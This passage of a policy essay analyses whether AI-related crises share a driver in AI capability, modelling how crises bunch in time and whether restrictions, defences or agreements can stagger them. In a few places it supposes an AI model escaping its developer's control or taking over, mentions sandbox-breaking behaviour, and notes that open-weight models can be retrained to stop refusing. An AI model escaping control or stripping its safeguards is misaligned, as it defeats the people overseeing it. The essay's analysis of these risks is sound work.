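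Real benchmarks are close to the second case. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers recent frontier models, reports 79% and finds no second factor larger than random data could produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one factor accounts for only about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI.

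The estimates differ partly because the researchers chose different models and tests. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure mostly test academic knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems, so a high figure is unsurprising. In the same paper, a programming benchmark had almost no correlation (0.04) with a benchmark of difficult general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

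One factor therefore usually explains at least half of the variation, but that does not prove that the scores have one cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose that maths and coding scores are unrelated among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If progress from year to year adds shared variation with a standard deviation of 10 points, the overall correlation is $100/(100+25)$, or 0.8. As with Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, a shared trend over time can produce the correlation, so developers might have improved maths and coding through entirely separate work and still have produced a strong general factor.

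Correlations can also arise because one ability helps another. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* discusses a similar possibility, that symptoms cause one another without any underlying disease. Sleeping badly, for example, makes someone tired, which makes it hard to concentrate. An AI model that learns to program can likewise check its arithmetic by writing code. Its scores in both subjects will then rise without a shared cause.

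Some of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models and reported that leaderboard scores also contain a lot of measurement noise.

Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one. Epoch describes a second dimension in its own data, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. It also publishes separate versions of the index for fields such as software engineering and mathematics, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The cybersecurity version needs benchmarks that the general index does not include, so a model's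 general score may be a poor guide to its hacking ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that a single scale of difficulty does not work for tasks that are trivial for humans but hard for AI.

The way developers build AI is better evidence that its abilities share a cause than the correlations between those abilities are. A general-purpose model acquires many abilities from the same training run, chips and methods. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) attributed recent advances mostly to developers continually using more resources. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the first principal component is largely a stand-in for a model's size. If that is right, the general factor reflects something developers choose, and smaller or slower increases in computing power would hold back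 most abilities together. Computing power and general training methods would then be like smoking, and the individual abilities like the carcinogens.

This also makes "slowing AI capability" less ambiguous. A developer could lower a new model's ECI by five points by training it with less computing power, or by leaving out its practice in maths and coding. Using less computing power would probably weaken the model across the board, including its knowledge of pathogens. Leaving out the maths and coding could keep that knowledge almost intact, so the second model might be far more useful to a terrorist despite having the same score. Anyone who proposes slowing the driver has to say what they would slow, and the ECI is better for measuring the result than for defining the intervention.

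### From test scores to social challenges

AI models' correlated test scores do not show that takeover, engineered pandemics and disputes over asteroids have a shared cause, because many other factors affect whether a model's abilities lead to a social crisis. The *International Scientific Report* notes that experts often disagree about AI's risks because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit them. A model that could help design a pathogen is less dangerous where companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. AI-generated propaganda does more harm in a country with no trusted newspapers.

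These other influences weaken the connection between challenges even if AI capability affects all of them. Suppose the severity of each of two challenges has a correlation of 0.5 with AI capability, and they share no other influences. Their correlation with each other is then only $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 0.25. This would be true even if a single general factor perfectly explained the benchmark scores.

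Wider access to AI can even worsen one challenge while easing another. If anyone can download a highly capable model, more people can use it to make weapons, whereas restricting it to one government or company reduces that number but concentrates power. The same level of capability could therefore lead to either danger, depending on a society's rules about access. For these two challenges, capability resembles total cholesterol in the first of Spirtes and Scheines' examples.

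Other challenges depend on capability more directly. AI systems cannot take over unless they are capable enough to overcome human resistance. This is true whatever the laws on access, so capability is a stable cause of takeover risk in Woodward's sense, though good safety methods could still prevent a takeover. Capability is a less stable cause of conflict in space, which also depends on rockets, treaties and relations between the great powers. Its link to the rights of digital minds is unclear, because no benchmark in the ECI measures whether a system can suffer. More capable systems may be more likely to have experiences, but nobody has established that they are. Growth in AI capability is therefore a plausible driver of much of the cluster, but its influence varies widely between challenges.

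### Competition as a deeper driver

AI capability is growing quickly partly because companies want customers and investors and governments want military and economic advantage. Albert argues that the challenges of AI come both from the technology itself and from its control by powerful, profit-seeking firms. He also argues that capitalism cannot fully explain rivalry between states. Ending the race between companies would therefore not end the race between countries.

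Competition could cause crises by speeding up capability growth and by pushing companies and armies to use new systems before anyone has tested them properly. Slowing capability growth, the driver, would directly address only the first of these.

We can compare the routes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose competition stayed as fierce as it is now but AI capability stopped growing. Companies would still cut prices and rush releases, and there would still be plenty of fraud and hacking, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Now suppose capability grew at today's pace under a single developer with no rivals. That developer would have less reason to hurry, but the risk of takeover and the question of digital minds would remain, and power would be more concentrated. So most of competition's contribution to the grand challenges seems to come through capability. In practice, though,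 a developer without rivals would probably slow down, and to that extent competition is the deeper cause.

A negative control would help to show how much of the cluster comes from competition rather than AI. Suppose rivalry between the United States and China made both countries build AI faster and build more nuclear missiles. The number of missiles would rise along with AI capability, even if AI had no part in designing or ordering them. Slowing AI would not reduce that number, but better relations between the two countries might reduce both dangers.

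Advances in AI could also intensify competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse count new competitive pressures among the grand challenges, because AI could give rivals more to gain from getting ahead. Competition and AI progress would then reinforce each other, so slowing either would ease the other.

A deeper cause is not always a better place to intervene. Tobacco advertising helps explain why people smoke, but governments can tax cigarettes without waiting for the advertising to stop. Competition is also too general a cause, since bakeries compete without endangering anyone. A narrower description, such as the race to build the most capable model, makes it clearer what somebody might change, but even that race could be reduced in ways that have different effects. A merger of the leading AI companies and an agreement between them to develop AI more slowly would both reduce competition, but the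 merger would concentrate power.

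## How a shared cause bunches crises in time

If AI capability drives much of the cluster, the dates of the challenges may be correlated, but that doesn't mean they will be close together. A cherry tree blossoms and fruits early in a warm year and late in a cold one, so the two dates are correlated even though they are about two months apart. Dates can also be close together without being correlated. Christmas and New Year's Day are only a week apart, but they aren't correlated, because neither date ever varies.

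A shared driver can affect the timing of crises in two ways. A fast-moving driver shortens the gaps between crises, and uncertainty about its speed means the crises may all come early or all come late. Governments need to prepare differently for these two problems, so it helps to model them separately.

### Thresholds on one scale

Imagine AI capability as a single scale with thresholds marked along it. Capability starts at $C_0$ and grows by $g$ points a year, and challenge $i$ arrives when capability reaches the threshold $\theta_i$. Its arrival time in years is:

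$$t_i = \frac{\theta_i - C_0}{g}$$

The time between challenges $i$ and $j$ is $(\theta_j - \theta_i)/g$. The starting point cancels out, so the gap depends only on the distance between the thresholds and the speed of growth.

Suppose eight challenges have thresholds 5 points apart, starting 5 points above today's level, and capability grows by 15 points a year. One challenge then arrives every four months, and all eight arrive within 32 months. At half that growth rate, one arrives every eight months, and all eight arrive within 64 months. The 15-point rate is close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the thresholds are invented, and nobody has shown that any grand challenge arrives at a particular score.

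In this model, a shared driver is not enough to bunch the challenges. If capability grew by one point a year, the same eight challenges would arrive five years apart, over forty years. They would still have a common cause, but few people would call them a crisis cluster.

An intelligence explosion would increase $g$ itself. Suppose capability grows by 15 points in the first year and 30 in the second. The first three challenges still arrive four months apart, but the other five arrive only two months apart, so the eighth comes after 22 months instead of 32. Because the later challenges are the most tightly bunched, a government that coped with the early ones could overestimate how much time it has left.

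Slowing the driver from the start multiplies every arrival time by the same factor, so it never changes the order. A government that would rather settle the rights of digital minds before it has to deal with new weapons can't use slower growth to change which comes first. Challenges that share a threshold still arrive together at any speed. Even challenges whose thresholds are one point apart arrive only 24 days apart when the driver grows 15 points a year, and 49 days apart at half that speed.

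Slowing the driver later has less effect. In the original example, three challenges arrive in the first year. If growth then halves, the other five come at eight-month intervals, and the last arrives at month 52.

A government knows neither the thresholds nor the speed, so it can't draw up a reliable timetable and prepare for each challenge in turn. Uncertainty about the speed would affect every date in such a timetable at once.

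### When the speed is uncertain

Suppose two challenges have thresholds 30 and 35 points above today's level, and growth is equally likely to be 7.5 or 15 points a year. If the challenges share a driver, they arrive eight months apart when growth is slow and four months apart when it is fast, for an average gap of six months.

Suppose instead that each challenge has its own driver, and each driver is independently equally likely to be slow or fast. Half the time, one driver is slow and the other is fast, which puts the challenges 20 or 32 months apart. The average gap rises to 16 months. Sharing a driver therefore brings the challenges closer together on average, without making either driver faster.

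A shared driver of uncertain speed shortens the average gap between challenges only if their thresholds are similar. If the thresholds are 5 and 40 points away, the average gap is 42 months whether or not the challenges share a driver. Separate drivers widen the average gap only when either challenge could arrive first, and here the nearer one arrives first even if its driver is slow and the other's is fast.

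Fast growth brings the first challenge early, when preparations have barely begun, and the others at short intervals after it. A government that has too little warning is therefore also likely to have too little time between crises.

So far we have assumed that the speed of growth determines exactly when each challenge arrives, but luck also matters. Whether a terrorist group tries to build a pathogen in a particular year depends on its members, its money and the police, as well as on AI. We can allow for this by treating the number of crises in a decade, $N$, as a Poisson variable whose mean depends on the driver's speed.

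If the mean is known to be 4, the chance of eight or more crises in the decade is about 5%. Suppose instead that the mean is 1 if AI progress is slow and 7 if it is fast, and that both are equally likely. The average is still 4, but the chance of eight or more rises to 20%:

| Crises in the decade | Mean known to be 4 | Mean equally likely to be 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 24% | 47% |
| 3 to 5 | 55% | 18% |
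| 6 or 7 | 16% | 15% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 20% |

Statisticians call the distribution in the right-hand column a mixed Poisson distribution. A decade close to the average is the most likely outcome if the mean is known, but unusual if it isn't. To handle every crisis in 95% of cases, a government needs capacity for seven crises with a known mean and ten with an unknown one.

The variance shows where the extra spread comes from. Let $\Lambda$ be the uncertain mean. The variance of $N$ is the average variance at a given speed plus the variance caused by not knowing the speed:

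$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = E[\operatorname{Var}(N \mid \Lambda)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[N \mid \Lambda])$$

A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so the first term is the average of 1 and 7, which is 4. The second term is the variance of $\Lambda$, which is $3^2$, or 9, because both possible values are 3 away from the average. The total is 13, compared with 4 when the mean is known.

Uncertainty about speed would raise the chance of many crises much less if each type of crisis had its own driver. Suppose there are eight types, and each driver is equally likely to be slow or fast, independently of the others. Each type then has a mean of either 1/8 or 7/8, so the overall average is still 4. Some drivers will probably be slow and others fast, so the differences largely cancel out. The variance is only about 5.1, and the chance of eight or more crises is 7%. Most of the rise from 5%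 to 20% therefore comes from all the crises depending on the same unknown speed.

The model assumes that crises are independent once the driver's speed is known. The driver affects them only by setting how often they happen. A laboratory accident in one country, for example, does not affect whether a coup succeeds in another. This is what Reichenbach called screening off, with the driver's speed as the common cause. The assumption fails if one crisis sets off the next.

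When we don't know how fast the driver is moving, early crises help us predict later ones. Suppose three crises arrive in the first five years of a decade. If we knew that the mean for the decade was 4, we would still expect two more in the second half. But if the mean was equally likely to be 1 (slow) or 7 (fast), three early crises make it 94% likely that the driver is moving fast, and we should expect 3.3 more. If the first five years bring none, we should expect only 0.6. The early crises in this model are only evidence of the driver's speed, but someone who saw three crises followed by three more might think that the early ones caused the later ones.

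The 1 and 7 are two possibilities for the same decade, and the 20% chance of eight or more crises reflects how little we know in advance about the speed of AI progress. Better measurements of that speed could therefore be very valuable even if they prevented no crises. That chance would fall to about one in 100,000 if a government learned that progress was slow, and rise to 40% if it learned that progress was fast. In the fast case, it could then hire staff and pass emergency laws before most of the crises arrived. Until it knows, it does better to make plans it can expand quickly than to build exactly enough capacity for four crises.

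Slowing the driver would help most if progress turned out to be fast. If it halved the larger mean from 7 to 3.5, the overall chance of eight or more crises in the decade would fall from 20% to just over 1%. However, the threshold model suggests that many of the crises avoided this decade would happen in the next, so the calculation shows only that slower growth spreads crises out.

### Sudden shocks

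Some shared causes act all at once. Reliability engineers study these causes because systems often rely on several copies of the same part for protection, and a single event can disable every copy. The standard simple treatment is the beta-factor model, which Fleming proposed for nuclear safety systems in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all the parts together.

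Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, so that $\beta = 0.1$. The chance that both fail is:

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

That is about 0.11%, eleven times what the hospital would expect if it ignored the shared cause. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.1% chance of contaminated fuel.

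A third generator of the same type would lower the chance of total failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because it would burn the same fuel. Halving the share of failures that come from contaminated fuel would lower it to 0.059% with just two generators, even if each generator still failed as often overall. Similarly, a country that relies on three agencies to respond to AI crises may be no safer than a country with one if all three use the same AI system for advice and that system fails.

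The beta-factor model gives the chance of failure on a single occasion, while the Marshall–Olkin model, which the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, describes when failures happen. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) cites Fleming, Marshall and Olkin, and Vesely, who adapted the Marshall–Olkin model to common-cause failures in nuclear engineering.

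*Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) gives the version for two components. Three kinds of shock can occur, independently of one another. One destroys only the first component, one destroys only the second, and one destroys both. If the waiting times for these shocks are $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_0$, the components fail at:

$$X_1 = \min(Y_1, Y_0), \qquad X_2 = \min(Y_2, Y_0)$$

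Each shock has a constant rate, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ or $\lambda_0$, so it is equally likely to strike in any week however long people have already waited. The correlation between the two failure times is:

$$\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

This is also the chance that both components fail at the same moment. If each generator fails at a rate of 0.01 a year and a tenth of that rate comes from a shared cause, the chance that both fail within the first year is again about 0.11%.

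Life insurers use the model for policies that cover a whole family. *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (2016) explains that relatives mostly die at different times and of different causes, but a single car or aircraft crash may kill several of them.

The Marshall–Olkin model gives a very different pattern of gaps between crises from the threshold model. Suppose that each of two crises arrives once in ten years on average, and that half of each rate comes from a shared shock. The two crises then have a one-in-three chance of arriving at the same moment. Otherwise, the second comes ten years after the first on average. The overall average gap is nearly seven years, which is misleadingly reassuring because in one case in three there is no gap at all.

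Making every kind of shock half as frequent would double the waiting times but leave the chance of simultaneous crises at one in three. Making only the shared shock half as frequent would lower that chance to one in five. A government that can't prevent the shared shock needs to be able to respond to both crises at once or protect at least one system from the shock.

The Marshall–Olkin model needs a separate rate for every possible group of components, so it soon becomes unwieldy as components are added. Eight challenges would require 255 rates. *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (Lagos, Navarro and Olivero, 2026) uses a simpler version in which all the components share the same wear, and each one fails when the total wear exceeds its own random tolerance.

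This is the threshold model again, with wear in place of AI capability. If wear builds up steadily, the components fail independently even though they share a driver. We can already predict how worn they will be on any date, so we learn nothing about the others when one fails. But if wear sometimes jumps, a single jump can push several components past their tolerances at once.

AI capability can jump too, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose that in the example with eight thresholds, capability jumps by 15 points at the end of each year instead of rising smoothly by 15 points over the year. The government then faces three new challenges on the same day after one year, three more after two years and two more after three years, even though average growth is no faster than before.

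Developers could halve the average growth rate in this example in two ways. If they make the same 15-point jumps every two years, the challenges still arrive in batches of up to three. If they release a model every year that is only 7.5 points better, no more than two challenges arrive together. Holding models back for longer and then releasing them with all the accumulated improvements would give governments more time between batches but wouldn't make the batches smaller.

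### Evidence from company defaults

For decades, economists have tried to tell these kinds of clustering apart in records of company defaults, or failures to repay debt. Defaults come in waves, and *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) lists three common explanations. A weak economy puts many companies at risk at once. One company's default can hurt its lenders and suppliers, which economists call contagion. Companies may also share a hidden weakness, called frailty.

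The collapse of the energy company Enron is an example of frailty. When its dubious accounting became public, investors raised their estimates of default risk at many other companies, including some in other industries and regions. Most of these companies probably had no direct dealings with Enron, but its collapse suggested that bad accounting was widespread, much as three early crises can reveal that AI progress is fast.

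In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether measurable shared factors could explain all the clustering in defaults by American corporations from 1979 to 2004. In effect, they divided those years into periods with the same expected number of defaults, so periods were shorter when more companies were at risk. If defaults were independent once the shared factors were known, the number in each period should have varied only as much as a Poisson variable does.

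The data did not fit. This could mean that there was contagion or frailty, or that the estimates of each company's risk were wrong, since the test also depended on those estimates. According to *Modelling corporate defaults* (2018), Lando and Nielsen (2010) used another test and reported no contagion. But *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) cites Azizpour and colleagues (2018), who found strong evidence of contagion even after allowing for measurable and hidden factors.

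An estimate that misses a shared factor can get the average right and still be far too low for the worst cases. Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, found that on their test portfolios, estimates based only on measurable factors understated by an order of magnitude the extreme losses that banks plan for. The mistake resembles planning for a known mean of 4 when the true mean is either 1 or 7.

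The explanations are even harder to tell apart when researchers have only yearly totals. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, used yearly default totals from the credit rating agency Moody's for 1920 to 2023. Conditions changed a great deal over that time. Among companies with low credit ratings, the average default rate rose from 0.9% a year in 1950–1979 to 4.2% a year in 1980–2023.

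Mori compared a shared-factor model with two models of contagion. In one, each default raises the risk for the surviving companies. In the other, a single infectious default puts every company without immunity into default, and further infectious defaults make no difference. The shared-factor model fitted best. But Mori proved that it predicts exactly the same yearly totals as a model in which default risk simply varies from year to year, so a good fit can't show why the companies defaulted together.

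He then let default risk vary from year to year and checked whether adding contagion still improved the fit. Contagion in which each default adds to the risk did improve it, both for all companies together and for those with low ratings. The other form of contagion was hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in conditions. The evidence for contagion was much weaker for companies with high ratings, which had only about two defaults a year.

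Global crises are rare, like defaults by highly rated companies, so a century of yearly totals would probably not reveal whether they shared a driver. Nobody will have that much data about advanced AI before having to decide how to prepare for it.

Smaller incidents, such as frauds and computer break-ins that use AI, could be more informative because there are enough of them to count. If the threshold model is right, each type of incident should begin at about the same level of capability wherever it occurs. For example, AI models tend to become fluent in English before less widely spoken languages, so scams that depend on fluent writing should reach speakers of those languages later, when models are about as fluent in them as they were in English when the English scams began.

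If capability jumps matter more, several types of incident should begin within weeks of a major release. If there is contagion, one type should follow another even in months when capability barely changes. If the incidents are linked only through the speed of AI progress, their numbers should no longer be correlated once researchers control for capability. These tests require the dates of individual incidents, since yearly totals would hide most of the differences.

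Unlike economists studying frailty, AI researchers can measure the suspected driver directly, though imperfectly, with benchmarks. However, a pattern found in scams might not hold for an AI takeover or a dispute over space, which depend on different abilities and institutions. Incident data could show that AI progress is faster than expected, but it would not show where the thresholds for the largest challenges lie.

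## Whether challenges driven by AI can be staggered

In the threshold model, a fast-moving driver brings challenges close together. People might still be able to separate them by moving one challenge at a time while AI capability keeps growing.

People can stagger a set of challenges if they can act on each one separately, whether or not the challenges share a cause. All the exams at a school have the same cause, the end of the school year, but the head teacher can still spread them over three weeks because each exam has its own slot in the timetable. Independent crises are usually impossible to schedule. A government can't postpone an earthquake until a bank run is over, for example.

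We can add these levers to the threshold model by giving each challenge its own delay, $d_i$:

$$t_i = \frac{\theta_i - C_0}{g} + d_i$$

The time between challenges $i$ and $j$ is then $(\theta_j - \theta_i)/g + (d_j - d_i)$. If two thresholds are 5 points apart and capability grows by 15 points a year, the challenges arrive four months apart. Delaying the second by a year widens the gap to 16 months, but delaying both by a year leaves the gap at four. Delaying only the first by four months makes them arrive together, and delaying it by a year makes it arrive eight months after the second. Separate levers can therefore change the order of the challenges, which slowing the driver can't do, but using the wrong lever can make a cluster worse.

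A shared driver makes it harder to control each challenge separately, because a general-purpose model gains many abilities from the same training. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that an AI system that gets better at writing code might also write code to replicate itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. One release can therefore cross several capability thresholds. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore gives it the same cybersecurity rating, "Critical", the highest in its safety framework, although its customers want help with medicines.

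The speed of the driver matters too, because each lever takes time and staff to build. If eight challenges arrive within 32 months, governments have to build up to eight levers in that time.

### Withholding one capability

A developer can train a powerful model and then block most people from using its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older Claude model answers when Fable's safeguards block a request. The public therefore gets the new model's mathematical ability but only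 the older model's hacking ability.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its general model and its biology model, which has the same weights but gives approved laboratories more answers. Infobae reports that in a test of knowledge that could help someone cause biological harm, the general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 29.2% of the questions, while the biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, refused 9.4%.

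Restricting access to a model delays only the challenges that come from the people it keeps out. The model's full capability exists inside the developer as soon as training ends. Restricting public access doesn't stop the developer from using the model to gain power, or the model from escaping the developer's control. Thieves who stole the weights could also run the model without the developer's filters.

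Filters also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as before. Even if that is true, there is commercial pressure to loosen them, because customers notice immediately when a filter blocks honest work, while a dangerous request that gets through may go unnoticed for months.

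Safeguards can also fail without anyone intending it. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the testers switched off the separate filters around it. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the filters worked, but they would have been the only protection if nobody had tested the model without them.

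A restriction may also be short. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. Twelve days later it put GPT-6.2 on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes the two models' cyber capabilities as comparable. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6.2, so the public may not be able to use everything that the vetted customers could. But a bank expecting several months between the releases would have had less than two weeks to prepare.

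Even if every leading company kept its restrictions, open-weight models would limit the delay. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests. If open-weight models catch up with the best restricted models within months, a restriction delays a challenge by only those months. Suppose the lag is nine months and two challenges would otherwise arrive four months apart. If companies withhold both capabilities, both challenges arrive nine months later and are still four months apart. If they withhold only the second, the gap grows to 13 months. Restrictions therefore stagger challenges only if companies apply them selectively, or if the lag is longer for some capabilities than for others.

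The lag may also shrink when progress speeds up. An open-weight developer that is 7.5 points behind reaches the same level six months later if capability grows by 15 points a year, but only three months later if it grows by 30. Distillation (training one model on another's answers) could shorten the lag further. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are trying to prevent unauthorised distillation of their models.

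### Building defences first

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which doesn't require delaying the dangerous ones. If a city already has good defences against new pathogens when somebody becomes able to make them, it may never face a crisis.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends defending against engineered pathogens by stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to identify and track new diseases, and fitting indoor spaces with far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne microbes with ultraviolet light. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the order in which AI applications appear depends partly on which projects attract investment. Collecting good data on a problem now, for instance, could let developers train a useful AI system for it sooner. During an intelligence explosion, a head start of a few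 months could let a solution arrive before the problem does.

Cybersecurity is the best test so far. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent much of 2026 using successive Claude models to find and fix flaws. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of vulnerability discovery. OpenAI researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla's work made Firefox safer against the models it had already used, but defenders need access to each new model before attackers get it. The twelve days between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 gave defenders a short head start.

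AI can also find software flaws faster than people can check and install the fixes. GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. CNA reports that OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings, along with proposed fixes. The maintainers still have to check each fix, and everyone who runs Linux has to install it.

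Defence is easier in cybersecurity than in some other fields, because once someone has written a fix, everyone can copy it at almost no cost. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. Drones may also favour attackers, because a swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Some challenges, such as deciding whether an AI system should have the right to own property, have no obvious defensive technology.

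### Postponing one application by agreement

Countries could also develop a technology but agree not to use it in a particular way for a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries agree not to launch settlement probes out of the Solar System for a limited time, or until such missions have broad support. This would give people time to work out how to govern other star systems, with help from superintelligent AI, before anyone claimed them. They also suggest rules on using space resources that would take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could accept such rules now without giving up anything they currently do.

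Interstellar probes are a good candidate for postponement because nobody yet makes money from settling other stars, and few countries or companies could launch one. But a single violation of an agreement to wait could do permanent damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever settled a star system first could probably defend it, and that a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach the nearest ten systems in about a decade. They also calculate that the minimum energy needed to send ten billion one-kilogram probes at that speed is less than the sun produces in a minute. The agreement would be easiest to enforce before companies built large solar farms in space, because many of them might then be able to break it.

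Similar agreements would be harder to enforce for weapons that people can make in secret, such as biological weapons, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a fleet of spacecraft. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that all major countries would probably prefer that nobody develops biological weapons, but that an agreement not to develop them is very hard to verify.

A country can postpone some uses of AI without waiting for its rivals. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, while accepting that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. Such a ban could make it harder for a government to use an automated force against its own people, and it would barely reduce military strength. Because a government planning a coup might ignore the ban, Amodei also proposes that the weapons themselves should respond to court orders and other lawful oversight,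 possibly through an off switch controlled by judges.

### Delays from experiments, factories and adoption

Some challenges arrive later even without deliberate staggering, because they need factories as well as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humans to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots, so an industrial boom would start relatively gradually. After that, robots might double industrial output every few years or even every few months. Building enormous nuclear arsenals and mining in space would probably require that growth first.

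However, natural delays also hold back defences, which can put challenges in a bad order. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, while a terrorist can release a pathogen without approval. If AI helps people design a disease and its cure in the same month, the cure could reach patients years after the disease. Amodei suggests that regulators start setting standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, and notes that faster approval could help with defence against biological weapons. Here, removing a delay would spread the challenges out better than adding one.

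Governments are also slow to adopt AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. If a company uses a new model on release and its regulator waits a year for permission, the regulator will be a year behind the company when the challenge arrives.

Slow adoption can help workers, because they have more time to retrain if jobs disappear over ten years rather than two. Amodei suggests ways to slow job losses without slowing AI itself. Governments could give tax breaks to employers that avoid layoffs, or pay wage insurance to people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Governments would have to keep paying for these policies as AI improved. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, Amodei thinks governments would probably need to provide long-term income support as well.

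### Safety thresholds crossed so far

AI companies keep lists of dangerous capabilities and announce when a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to help develop better AI. It uses two main levels, "High" and "Critical". Its new ratings have come in this order:

| Date | Model | New rating | Time since the previous one |
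|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | about 7 months |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | about 7 months |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | about 2½ months |

OpenAI assigned the first two ratings as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the models were that dangerous. It was more definite about GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model rated Critical can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber features at release.

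The November rating applies to models OpenAI releases outside the company. The rating may be especially important because AI that helps with AI research could speed up the driver and make every later challenge arrive sooner.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, the company came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

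These dates suggest that general progress in AI can push dangerous abilities over their thresholds at different times, even though the same models cross them. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a new level in AI self-improvement, but SecureBio found mixed changes in its biological abilities, with no distinct step up. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on the same day, was also Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but did not reach High in AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

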